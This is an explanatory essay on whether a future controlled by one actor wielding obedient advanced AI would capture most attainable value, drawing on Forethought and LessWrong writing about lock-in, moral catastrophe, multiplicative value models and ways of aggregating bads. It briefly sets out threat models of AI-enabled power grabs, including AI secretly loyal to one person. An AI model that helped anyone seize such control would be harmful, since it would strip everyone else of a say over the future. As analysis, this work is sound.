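# Would a future shaped by one actor's values capture most of the attainable value?

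## What is being asked, and how is the value of a future measured?

Advanced AI could let one person, or a few people who think alike, decide how the long-run future goes. Philosophers and AI researchers have begun to ask how good that future would be. They compare it with the best future humanity could have reached, which is a more demanding standard than the present. The answer depends partly on the ethical question of what makes a future good, and partly on what people do once nobody can stop them. Most of the writing that frames the question this way dates from 2025 and 2026. Much of it comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI, and from LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality.

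### One controller, and an AI that obeys

Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. AI could remove that need. *AI-enabled power grabs*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that anyone with enough computing infrastructure can copy an AI indefinitely, so one person could command an army of AI agents. Developers might also build systems that seem to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to one person. *Extreme power concentration*, from the same organisation, adds that automation lowers the value of human labour, and that a company whose AI takes over the work of developing AI might pull far ahead of every rival. A single controller here is one person, or a small like-minded group, whose decisions direct advanced AI and through it the long-run future. A powerholder is anyone with an independent share in deciding how the future's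 resources are used.

Space settlement could make the controller's choices last. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues that settling other star systems is feasible and even likely, and that it could begin within years or decades if AI sets off explosive industrial growth. The first wave of settlement would capture essentially all the resources that will ever be within reach. If a settled star system is easier to defend than to attack, whoever sends the fastest probes may keep those resources for good. Waiting for a bad ruler to be replaced, the usual remedy, might then never work. This is called lock-in, which means that an arrangement or a set of values is fixed so firmly that later people cannot change it.

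This question is separate from the alignment problem, which is whether engineers can get AI to do what its operators want. This report assumes they can. A LessWrong post also titled *Extreme power concentration* makes the same assumption and observes that a problem remains, because obedient AI gives immense power to whoever directs it.

Whether an actor gains power legitimately is a separate question from how good the resulting future would be. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) sets aside several objections to concentrated power: it is unfair, many ways of getting it are illegitimate, and many of them favour bad people. MacAskill likewise leaves open whether a great future must come about through a just process. So an argument that one controller would use the future well does not justify seizing power, and people can condemn the seizure without showing that the controller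 would use the future badly. The question of value is more interesting for an ordinary or well-meaning controller, because it takes little argument to show that a sadist would ruin the future.

### Value by gambles

Calling one future "half as good" as another requires a unit of value. Counting people, or happiness per person, would assume a particular moral view. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill instead use gambles to measure value.

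They begin with two fixed points. Near-term extinction counts as 0, where extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. A best feasible future counts as 1. This is a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, in the judgement of someone much better informed than anybody is now; of ten thousand equally likely ways for things to turn out, it is roughly the best. To value some other future F, compare F for certain with a gamble that yields a best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. Adjust p until the two are equally good. That p is the value of F:

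v(F) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Extinction is set at 0 and a best feasible future at 1, so a future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of each. Futures worse than extinction have negative values. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the choice of 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale, but once these two points are set, every other future has a definite value.

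The method comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk, which Moorhouse and MacAskill apply to how good outcomes are rather than to one person's preferences. It requires that any two prospects can be compared, that the rankings never run in a circle, that no outcome is infinitely better than another, and that adding the same chance of a third outcome to both prospects never reverses their ranking. Some reasonable moral views break these rules, and philosophers disagree about whether value can be measured this way at all.

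In the future that Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on or near Earth, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. Bargaining has replaced war, the natural world has recovered, and there is very little suffering among animals or artificial minds. If extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future is worth 1, then a gamble with a 60% chance of a best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction is worth 0.6. Someone who would rather have common-sense utopia for certain than take this gamble values it above 0.6, while someone who prefers the gamble values it below 0.6. Seeing whether the second person also prefers a 50–50 gamble would show whether they value it below 0.5. If its value were as low as 0.05, even a 10% chance of a best feasible future, with a 90% chance of extinction, would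 be better.

Many people will recoil from that last comparison, and probably from the 60–40 one. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that, for this reason, their view that few futures come near the best does not seem intuitively obvious. They also make the comparisons somewhat easier to accept by distinguishing what one should hope for from what one may choose. If the gamble is better, one should hope for it, but choosing it might still be very wrong, because it runs a large risk of extinction on other people's behalf. Their case for overruling the intuition rests on how many separate things must go right for a future to come near the best.

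Two thresholds recur in the debate. A mostly-great future is worth more than 0.5, and a eutopia is worth more than 0.9. A moral view is easygoing if many likely futures are mostly great on that view, and fussy if very few are (for example, under 1% if nobody makes a serious effort to bring about the best outcomes).

A step from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as one from 0.45 to 0.55, so crossing 0.5 adds no extra value. Whether a single controller would capture "most of the value" can refer to the chance of passing 0.5 or to the expected value, and these two measures can rank the same options differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller has a 10% chance of producing a best feasible future, worth 1, and otherwise produces one worth 0.05. The expected value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. A world of shared power that always ended up at 0.2 would have a higher expected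 value but no chance of passing 0.5.

### The island

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a great future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew might reach the island because it is so large and close that almost any course leads there. If it is small, they might still reach it because they know where it is and all steer for it. Or, if most of the crew care about other things, the few who want to reach the island might make a deal with the rest and get there in a small boat.

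On easygoing views, a wide range of futures would be mostly great. One such view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill label "easygoing liberalism", holds that material abundance and personal freedom are more or less sufficient, so a common-sense utopia already counts as mostly great. Where many people hold power, they may drift into a free and abundant society without anyone planning it. Under a single controller, they can still get there, but only if the controller allows it.

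Forethought's companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), examines whether people would work together toward a mostly-great future. This would take strong convergence, in which most people with power come to the same correct moral view on reflection and act on it. With a single controller, only that controller has to do this. If nearly everyone would converge in this way, it would hardly matter whom the AI obeyed, and even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of a mostly-great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't believe in convergence that strong, but they found that "a surprising number of readers" of their drafts did. The chance that a randomly chosen controller would reach the correct view and act on it equals the share of people who would, so if few people would, a single controller is unlikely to bring about a mostly-great future.

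Bargaining requires much less agreement. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and are content with the Milky Way, while a small group wants as much total wellbeing as possible and would accept all the other reachable galaxies. Each side can have nearly everything it wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this kind of deal moral trade. They regard it as the most likely route to a mostly-great future if the target is narrow, and they consider cases where as few as one person in a million aims at the good.

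A single controller rules out this route, because nobody else has anything to trade with. Forethought names concentration of power as a blocker for a related reason, which is that the fewer people hold power, the less likely any of them is to have the right view. If one person in a million has it, a million powerholders drawn at random would more likely than not include such a person, while a single controller drawn at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of being one. A small ruling group could still make some deals, but people who seize power together are often already similar (employees of one AI company, for instance) and so have fewer differences that would make trade worthwhile.

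Someone who already knows what a future that captures most of the attainable value would look like could also take control by force and bring it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this possibility in a footnote but don't pursue it, because they see no reason why people with correct moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force. Yet anyone who hopes for the right single controller is counting on something like this, unless they expect the controller to learn what to aim for after taking power.

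### The estimates and the positions

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. The *Better Futures* essays followed in August 2025. The opening essay divides the task into surviving and flourishing and compares the two with illustrative numbers. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving humanity can expect a future worth 0.1 out of a possible 1, then removing every risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that very good futures are a narrow target, and *Convergence and Compromise* examines whether people would reach one anyway. The last two essays argue that choices made fairly soon can have permanent effects and propose responses, starting with preventing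 autocracy after the arrival of human-level AI. A supplement sets out the opening argument more formally.

After meeting some of the arguments about convergence and trade, MacAskill raised his own estimate from under 1% to about 10%. After working through them in more depth, he lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. These figures are one philosopher's considered judgements, and a tenfold change in three years suggests that they are tentative. They cover all futures in which humanity survives, including those where many people share power. MacAskill gives no separate figure for a single controller. By his reasoning, that figure would presumably be lower, because trade helped raise his estimate and a single controller would have no one to trade with.

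MacAskill and Moorhouse hold that a near-best future is a narrow target, that people would probably not all converge on it, and that the best hope of reaching it is trade among people with different values. *The value of moral diversity* gives a rough estimate that, considering only the chance of reaching a near-best future, the ideal number of powerholders would be between 10,000 and a million, each as different from the others as two people picked at random. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argued for aiming at "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer itself towards something truly good, and warned that any single democratic country has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian.

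Seth Herd, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, is more hopeful about a single controller. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Herd (2026) calls himself "guardedly optimistic" because people tend to become better in good circumstances, and near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances there could be. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few* (2026), cousin_it disagrees and expects an elite in charge of such AI to mistreat everyone else. Herd worries most about a world in which everybody has an AI capable of taking over, which he thinks is riskier than one person in charge, but he believes that he and cousin_it would both prefer to avoid either outcome. A forum post titled *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* extends the optimism to ruthless people. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly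 what someone would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The post claims only that a dictator's reflected values would be no worse than those extrapolated from a random non-human mammal or a current chatbot.

Some of this disagreement comes from how the value of a future is measured. Herd argues that a controller who cares even slightly more about people's wellbeing than about their suffering need only tell the AI to make life better for them. Suppose he is right and the result is a common-sense utopia. On an easygoing view, that future is worth more than 0.5. On a fussy view, it might be worth 0.01, even though everyone living in it would be delighted. Herd and MacAskill could therefore agree on everything the controller would do and still disagree about whether most of the future's value had been lost.

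## How could a future that looks wonderful lose most of its value?

For a future full of delighted people to be worth only 0.01, something very large would have to be missing or wrong, and those people would have to overlook it or not mind. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this is less far-fetched than it sounds, because people have nearly always lived with serious moral flaws, often without noticing them.

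### Catastrophes that people lived with

Since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid rank by birth. These arrangements came from people's beliefs, not from a shortage of resources, and often even the victims did not see them as wrong. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) argues that most societies have been guilty of serious wrongdoing without knowing it, so the present one probably is too. The Romans, for example, thought themselves civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had given up human sacrifice, yet they still crucified people and kept slaves.

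Williams's second argument doesn't depend on history. Present practices could be horribly wrong in many separate ways. Even if each mistake is unlikely, it may be likely that at least one is real. To use invented figures, if there were fifteen independent possible mistakes, each with a 5% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

Williams writes about wrongdoing, while Moorhouse and MacAskill use "moral catastrophe" to mean a large loss of value, regardless of who is to blame. The induction therefore only partly applies to their sense of the term, since a society can do something terrible and still achieve most of the value it could.

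Moorhouse and MacAskill also survey today's moral outlooks. Most religious views imply that most people follow the wrong faith or none. Opponents of abortion object to the more than 70 million performed each year. Cosmopolitans, who care about people equally wherever they live, see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases. Socialists object to extreme inequality, and environmentalists object to the loss of species. Tens of billions of animals a year live in misery on farms, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. These outlooks contradict one another, so the survey is poor evidence for any particular flaw, but it is better evidence that the present falls far short of what it could be, whichever outlook is correct. None of these outlooks implies that the world is worse than extinction, or even that it is getting worse.

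Someone with an easygoing view can accept all this and still think abundance might make the world nearly ideal, just as a cure might turn the poor life of someone in chronic pain into a nearly ideal one. So Moorhouse and MacAskill need to identify flaws that would persist despite wealth and freedom.

### What abundance would not fix

The most obvious way is by being too small. Common-sense utopia stays on or near Earth, and a galaxy's worth of flourishing could be billions of times more valuable than one solar system's. This assumes that value keeps growing with resources, which many people would deny. Expanding would not make anyone already in the society better off, so nobody would have a selfish reason to do it, and nobody would complain if it never happened. Herd's controller, who tells the AI to make life better for people, could get that without ever settling another star.

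Population size raises a further problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the same resources could support either 10 billion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 100 each or a trillion people with 5 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is five times better, at 5 trillion against 1 trillion. A critical-level view instead adds up how far each person's wellbeing is above or below some positive level. If that level is 10, the small population scores 900 billion and the large one minus 5 trillion. If the critical-level view is right, a controller who followed the total view could therefore create a future worse than one with no people at all, while believing it to be the best available.

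A future could also lose most of its value by lacking variety. On the total view, the best future may consist almost entirely of copies of whichever life yields the most wellbeing. MacAskill finds that unacceptable. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), he proposes that further lives add less and less value once enough similar ones exist, so a universe of copies would fall far short of a varied one. The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people building AI, rejects the idea that a theorist can calculate the best future in advance. Its essay *Optimization and its Discontents* draws on John Stuart Mill's idea of "experiments in living" to argue that people find out what is worth wanting by living differently and arguing about it. If that is right, a controller who settles the answer early is likely to get it wrong. But the argument doesn't support the easygoing view either,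 because nobody could yet know that common-sense utopia is close to the best.

Digital minds may come to vastly outnumber biological ones. If the law treats them as software, their owners can do what they like with them. Even if they never suffered, they might have far worse lives than they could have had. Switching one off might be a death, and owning one might be wrong even if it enjoyed its work. Giving them full rights is risky too, because they could multiply quickly and soon hold most of the votes, which would be a disaster if there is something distinctively important about human values. A controller could get all this wrong through a mistaken moral belief, through indifference, or by accepting the convenient idea that digital minds are mere tools. AI advisers with biased training might encourage that idea. Where many people share power, those with the right view may also be outvoted.

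Wellbeing might consist of good experiences, of getting what one wants, or partly of goods such as knowledge and friendship. These theories have similar practical implications today, because money, health and education usually help on all three accounts. Their implications diverge once a civilisation can design minds from scratch. It could build what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. If experience is all that matters, a future of rich human lives wastes resources that could have supported these machines, but a future full of them loses almost all of its potential value if friendship and knowledge matter as well.

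Somebody also has to decide who gets space. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill warns that a first-come, first-served rule, which he thinks reasonably likely, could squander almost all potential value. Equal shares could also waste a lot if trade is difficult, because many people would own star systems they have no use for. On some environmentalist views, people should leave most of the cosmos alone, but on other views doing so would lose almost all of its value. A single controller would avoid disputes between owners, but the outcome would then depend on one person's opinion of what space is for.

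Moorhouse and MacAskill add many more candidates, from tolerating some suffering for the sake of autonomy to banning the most valuable goods as unnatural. Impatience is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a ruler discounts value by 2% for each year of delay, and can make next year better by one unit at the cost of half a unit in every year from two centuries on. After discounting, the losses come to only about 0.44 units, so the ruler accepts. Over a million years, the actual loss is about half a million units. (In Moorhouse and MacAskill's version the losses begin after 150 years, which is slightly too soon. The discounted losses would be 1.2 units, and the ruler would refuse.)

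For most of these choices, no option is safe on every reasonable view. That doesn't show which losses are real, and someone confident in easygoing liberalism can dismiss much of the list. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a psychological reason to doubt that confidence. People often think their lives would be nearly perfect with one more thing, and once they have it they want something else. Ideal societies may seem within reach for the same reason. But the comparison is imperfect, because people in a mediocre future might never feel that anything was missing, especially if they had engineered their own preferences.

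In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), Moorhouse warned against imagining a future as barren just because it is worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one. The joy and freedom in such a future would be real and could far exceed all the good people have enjoyed so far.

### The 2009 argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future would be almost worthless unless detailed human values shaped it, and that losing even one of those values could spoil it. A mind with nearly all of them but no sense of boredom might replay a single perfect experience until the end of time. A mind that valued pleasant feelings, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, might feel that it had found love or made a great discovery when it had done neither. A third mind might make real discoveries but place no value on experience,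 leaving nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky was unsure whether this third case was possible.

He thought that several omissions would be fatal, though not every one. According to *In Praise of Boredom*, losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would destroy most of the future's expected value. The examples are persuasive partly because each involves a mind that pursues its remaining goals to the limit. A ruler who cared little for novelty but didn't want to repeat one experience forever would do much less damage.

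Yudkowsky was worried about minds without human values. He could accept a future of strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures, provided that their civilisation had inherited its values from humanity. By that standard, an ordinary human controller starts well, since nearly everyone feels sympathy, gets bored and cares about conscious experience. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's 2025 version, the danger lies within human values. Thoughtful people already disagree about the possible flaws, and everyone in the flawed future may approve of it. An AI that faithfully carried out a decent person's wishes might come close to meeting Yudkowsky's condition and still produce a future worth very little on Moorhouse and MacAskill's account.

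### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to explain how one flaw could do so much damage. They give a future a score between 0 and 1 on each of N factors, such as population or the treatment of digital minds, and multiply the scores:

V = U₁ × U₂ × … × U_N

Each score is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A future's scores might be 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. These average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

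Because the scores are independent and each averages 0.5, the expected value of V is 0.5 multiplied by itself N times. With five factors, this is 1/32, or about 0.03. The chance that V exceeds any given x is:

P(V > x) = 1 − x(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = ln(1/x)

This formula gives the following values:

| Possible future | V | As a share of a best feasible future |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.009 | 0.015 |
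| Mean | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.05 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 1 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill present the model with the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future, but their formal definition uses the 99.99th. Under the formal definition, a mostly-great future needs V above 0.32, and about 0.6% of futures qualify. With the 99.9th percentile, about 1.5% would. These figures fall on either side of the 1% threshold they suggest for a fussy view. The share of futures that are mostly great also depends on the number of factors. Under the formal definition, it is about 4% with three factors and about 1.5% with four.

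Multiplying the scores affects the result far more than either choice. Averaging the five scores instead, with everything else unchanged, makes about 62% of futures mostly great. The list of possible flaws is the same whether the scores are multiplied or averaged, so it can't show whether mostly great futures are rare without a reason to multiply.

There is good reason to multiply some factors together. On many views, a civilisation of any size has no value if nobody in it is conscious. Wealth also seems to follow a roughly multiplicative pattern, in which people who do well on every contributing factor end up hundreds of times richer than those who do well on most. The case is weaker for other factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a world of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal, but someone might find that world dull and still value it above 0.5. If the worst possible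 score on each factor were 0.5 rather than 0, the expected value of V with five factors would be about 0.24. Their analogy with a person's life also supports only a milder conclusion. Someone whose life goes well apart from severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to an average person than to the luckiest people, but that is still a long way from zero.

### Would one controller's mistakes go together?

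The five scores are unlikely to be independent. Someone who thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about population too, and several of the possible flaws depend on the same moral theory. Positive correlation raises the expected value of the future even if the average score on each factor stays at 0.5. In the extreme case, all five scores are the same number U, so V = U⁵ and its expected value is 1/6, more than five times what it is when the scores are independent. If the best feasible future stays fixed at 0.64, the chance of a mostly-great future rises from 0.6% to about 20%.

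*How to Make the Future Better* concludes from this that one decision-maker might be better than many, even if that person does somewhat worse on each factor on average, because a chance of getting everything right can be worth more than near-certainty of getting only some things right. On the five-factor model, a perfectly consistent controller could average 0.36 on each factor and still match many independent decision-makers who average 0.5. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing and admits that it counts against his general preference for spreading power. But he wants a more thorough investigation before anyone acts on it, because centralised power has a terrible record.

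Small changes to these assumptions could reverse the result. If sharing power raised the average score from 0.5 to 0.7 and the factors stayed independent, the expected value would be 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. That is about the same as under a perfectly consistent controller who averages 0.5. The scores might also be correlated under shared power, because good AI advice could improve many people's decisions on many issues at once.

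One person's judgements can be good on some questions and bad on others. A controller committed to the total view might settle every reachable galaxy and fill them all with copies of one life. If size and variety both matter, this conviction raises the future's score for size but lowers its score for variety. Suppose the two scores are U and 1 − U, where U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Their expected product is 1/6, compared with 1/4 for two independent scores, so here the controller's consistency makes the future worse in expectation.

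Carl Shulman, who has written with Nick Bostrom on digital minds, raised a different objection in the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's forum summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025). He argued that if value is extremely fragile, people who fix one problem will still get many others wrong. They might raise the future's value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best possible, a tenfold gain that leaves almost all the value lost. Far more is at stake if better reasoning, bargaining and wealth would lead society to get things right anyway, so in that case it is especially valuable to prevent a disruption such as a "nasty whimsical permanent dictatorship". MacAskill replied that the objection works if value depends on a hundred factors, but perhaps not if it depends on five. He added that people could also act in cases where society has got all but one factor right, or improve all the factors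 together.

A single controller could therefore prevent the loss of most value or cause it, depending on how well society would do without one. One careful person in charge might do better if divided decision-making would keep leaving one factor or another near zero, but is mainly a risk if a free society would get most things right.

### Futures worse than extinction

In the model, V can never fall below zero, so no future can be worse than extinction. But a civilisation could mistreat digital minds on an enormous scale, or spread suffering wild animals across the galaxy. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* complained that the series assumes a positive future by default. Moorhouse agreed that the series leaves out negative futures. He said he and MacAskill did this to keep the argument focused, and that they did not consider such futures very unlikely or safe to ignore.

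The omission affects the results. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.05 of a best feasible one. If one future in ten were instead worth −0.5 and the rest still averaged 0.05, the overall average would fall just below zero. Allowing negative scores would not fix the model, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so two terrible mistakes would make a good future. In the original model, a higher score for size can only help, but if a controller is wrong about digital minds and their lives are worse than nothing, each additional galaxy it settles adds to the harm.

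## Which moral views make the target narrow, and which make it broad?

Moral views differ enormously about how value grows with resources, and therefore about how much one more galaxy adds to a future, for good or ill. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill use these differences to sort views into easygoing and fussy ones. They ask whether there is a limit to how good a world can be, whether that limit covers the whole universe or only humanity's part in it, and how good and bad things add up. They conclude that almost every plausible view is fussy, but some steps in their argument are much stronger than others.

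### Twice the resources, twice the value

On a linear view, twice the resources, equally well used, count for twice as much. The total view is the standard example. Each region of space and time contributes its own value whatever happens elsewhere, so the value of the whole is the sum of its parts. Let s be the share of reachable resources that a civilisation uses, and let e be the value it gets from each unit, as a fraction of what the best possible use would yield. If a best feasible future uses nearly everything in nearly the best way, any other future is worth roughly

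v = s × e

The expansion of space limits what anyone can reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that a light signal sent today could never reach anything more than about 16.5 billion light years away, which rules out over 95% of the galaxies now observable but leaves about 20 billion. A society that used the Milky Way perfectly while the other reachable galaxies went to waste would have e = 1 but s = 1/(20 billion), so its future would be worth 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The reachable galaxies contain about 10²² stars, so a common-sense utopia around just one of them would be worth at most 10⁻²². On a linear view, a controller who gives everyone on Earth a wonderful life but never expands to other stars captures almost none of the attainable value.

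Value could also grow without limit but not in proportion to resources. If it grew faster, for example with the square of resources, half the galaxies would yield only a quarter of the value, and it could be worth accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly sooner. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this view very implausible. They also set aside views on which value grows without limit but more slowly than resources, because they think these share most of the faults of both linear and bounded views. Even if that is right, some of these views make the target fairly broad. Suppose value grows with the logarithm of the number of stars put to good use. The Milky Way has about 5 × 10¹¹ of the 10²² stars, so a controller who settled only this galaxy, and settled it well, would capture 11.7/22, or 0.53, of the attainable value. Common-sense utopia around one star would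 still capture only about 0.01.

### How much better is the best use?

Reaching every galaxy is not enough on a linear view, because e matters as much as s. A civilisation that used 80% of the reachable resources at 60% of the best possible efficiency would be worth 0.48, just short of mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that e would usually be far lower than 60%. They argue that value per unit of resources is fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses are enormously better than nearly all the others. If the values of different regions add up, some single arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best outcome consists of as many copies of it as possible. That arrangement might be a planet with a history lasting for ages, or a moment of simple bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. A civilisation could use the same matter in many other ways,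 and they think very few of these would be at least half as valuable as the best one.

There is little evidence for this. Wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes all have fat-tailed distributions, but these are weak evidence about the value of possible lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill also cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who said something similar about the moments before his epileptic seizures. They concede that both men were probably exaggerating.

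The only systematic data in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) come from a small survey that asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, about their most intense pleasures and pains. Removing likely bots left 97 respondents. For both pleasure and pain, the median respondent rated the most intense experience as twice as intense as the second most intense. Between six and seven such doublings would make the most intense experience a hundred times as intense as the mildest. But the answers depended heavily on the question. When the same people rated the same experiences from 0 to 10, more than 85% gave scores that implied a smaller gap. The answers also resembled a fat-tailed distribution more than a normal one, but Gómez-Emilsson and Percy rescaled all the ratios to run from 0 to 1 before making this comparison, so it tested the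 shape of the distribution and not how far apart the experiences were. They call the survey a pilot and acknowledge that people may exaggerate, misremember or be bad at ratios.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would measure intensity, but the argument depends on value per unit of resources. If feeling ten times as much takes ten times the energy, intensity could vary hugely while e hardly varied. On the other hand, there was no evolutionary pressure for human brains to feel as much as matter can feel, and engineers might do far better. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that if efficiency is the product of several factors, its distribution will have a fat tail. This applies the multiplicative model of the future to a single unit of resources, and it raises the same doubts about whether to multiply.

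They also argue that uncertainty is enough to show that the target is narrow, because someone unsure whether the tail is fat should have a fat-tailed expectation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best use of resources is equally likely to be 1.25 times or 1,000 times as good as ordinary human flourishing. On average, it is about 500 times as good. But if the lower figure is true, a civilisation that fills galaxies with ordinary flourishing achieves 80% of the attainable value, so it still has a 50% chance of a mostly-great future. This uncertainty greatly increases how much value could be lost, but it doesn't show that the target is narrow.

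The claim about fat tails therefore matters most for a controller who lets people choose where to settle and how to live. Such a controller might easily get s close to 1, and the future would then be worth about e. That could be 0.8 or 0.001, and nobody has conclusive evidence either way.

Someone who holds the total view might have stranger reasons to care less about the last few billion galaxies. If there is some chance of producing infinite value, a civilisation would try the most promising methods first, and later attempts would add less and less to the chance of success. Something similar could apply to bargaining with distant civilisations, or with beings who might be simulating this one. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave these possibilities to others, but point out that they do little to broaden the target, because an unambitious controller would be no more likely to pursue infinite value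 than to fill the universe with bliss.

### A limit on the value of the universe

Value may have an upper limit, so that once a world is good enough, making it bigger or better adds very little. Such a limit may not support an easygoing view, though it seems to, because it most naturally applies to the universe as a whole, and humanity can affect only a tiny part of that. According to Ord, the evidence strongly suggests that the universe is much larger than the region anyone will ever reach or observe, and it may be infinite. If so, it very probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, and humans cannot influence how well they do.

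Even if value is bounded, it can be almost linear over the range that humanity can affect. Let x be the total amount of good in the universe, and let its value be x/(x + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Suppose the rest of the universe already contains a million times as much good as humanity could ever add. If humanity then uses half of its resources, it achieves half of the value it could have added, to six decimal places. In this case, the unambitious controller again captures only about 10⁻²² of the attainable value.

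This is one of the better arguments in *No Easy Eutopia*, although it doesn't cover every bounded curve. On the curve 1 − e⁻ˣ, with x counted in common-sense utopias, each additional utopia closes 63% of the remaining gap to the upper limit, however much good already exists. A single common-sense utopia is therefore worth 0.63 on the gamble scale, regardless of what happens in other galaxies. But the curve falls steeply for bad futures. A future that made the universe worse by ten utopias' worth of misery would have a value of about −22,000, so a one-in-22,000 chance of it would cancel out the certainty of the best future. Anyone who took this view would have a low standard for good futures but would have to hope for extinction even when the risk of such a bad future was quite small.

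### A limit on what humanity adds

The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes, ignoring what happens elsewhere. Everything then depends on how high it is. If it is so high that even 20 billion galaxies of flourishing would come nowhere near it, the view is again linear in practice. To match the intuition that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as things get, value has to level off at around the scale of one star system. The following curve has that property:

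v(g) = g/(g + 1)

Here g is the amount of good, and one unit is a common-sense utopia around one star. One unit is worth 0.5, the threshold of a mostly-great future, and ten units are worth 0.91. Inefficiency matters much less than on a linear view, because scale can make up for it. A civilisation that gets only 1% of the possible value from each star can reach the threshold by settling a hundred stars.

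Few futures would be wholly good, so the view also needs a way to count bads. Let b be the amount of bad, where one unit is as bad as common-sense utopia is good, and let v(−b) = −b/(b + 1), the mirror image of the curve for goods. Separate aggregation applies the curve to goods and bads individually and then adds the results, v(g) + v(−b). Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the curve, v(g − b). Suppose humanity can produce either 10 units of good with 1 of bad, or 5 units of good with no bad. On separate aggregation, the mixed future is worth 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41 and the pure one is worth 0.83. On joint aggregation, the pure future is still worth 0.83, but the mixed one is worth v(9) = 0.9 and is therefore better.

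A civilisation could spread to all 10²² stars and make things go wonderfully around every one except a single star, where things are as bad as they are good elsewhere. On separate aggregation, the goods are worth almost exactly 1 and the one bad star is worth −0.5, so the future just misses being mostly great. Proportionally, that star is like spending a few millionths of a cent of the world's current wealth, around $400 trillion, on something bad. Forethought's essay concludes that separate views are also fussy, but in a different way, because they require a future with practically no bads.

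The verdict is less silly than the proportion makes it sound. The one bad star has about a hundred billion people living in misery as deep as the joy of common-sense utopia, and it isn't absurd to think that this greatly reduces the future's value. It is harder to accept that nothing in the rest of the universe could make up for it.

Many people also think there is no limit to how bad things can get, because a terrible world twice the size would be twice as bad. On that version, bads count in full, as −b. The table compares four futures on each view. Its linear column generously assumes that common-sense utopia is the best possible use of a star.

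| Future | Linear | Separate | Separate, bads unlimited | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One star, all good | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten stars, 1% bad | 10⁻²¹ | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| All 10²² stars, one of them bad | 1 | just under 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| All 10²² stars, 1% bad | 0.98 | almost 0 | −10²⁰ | 1 |

On the separate views, if 1% of whatever a civilisation creates is bad, the value of its future peaks at about ten stars. By a hundred stars the value has fallen to 0.49, and it keeps falling towards zero as the civilisation spreads, because the goods have reached their limit while the bads continue to accumulate. So a controller who kept society small and took great care to prevent suffering would do far better than one who settled everything and tolerated a few flaws. Separate views might also favour central control, since a cruel independent powerholder with one star could destroy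 half the value of the universe.

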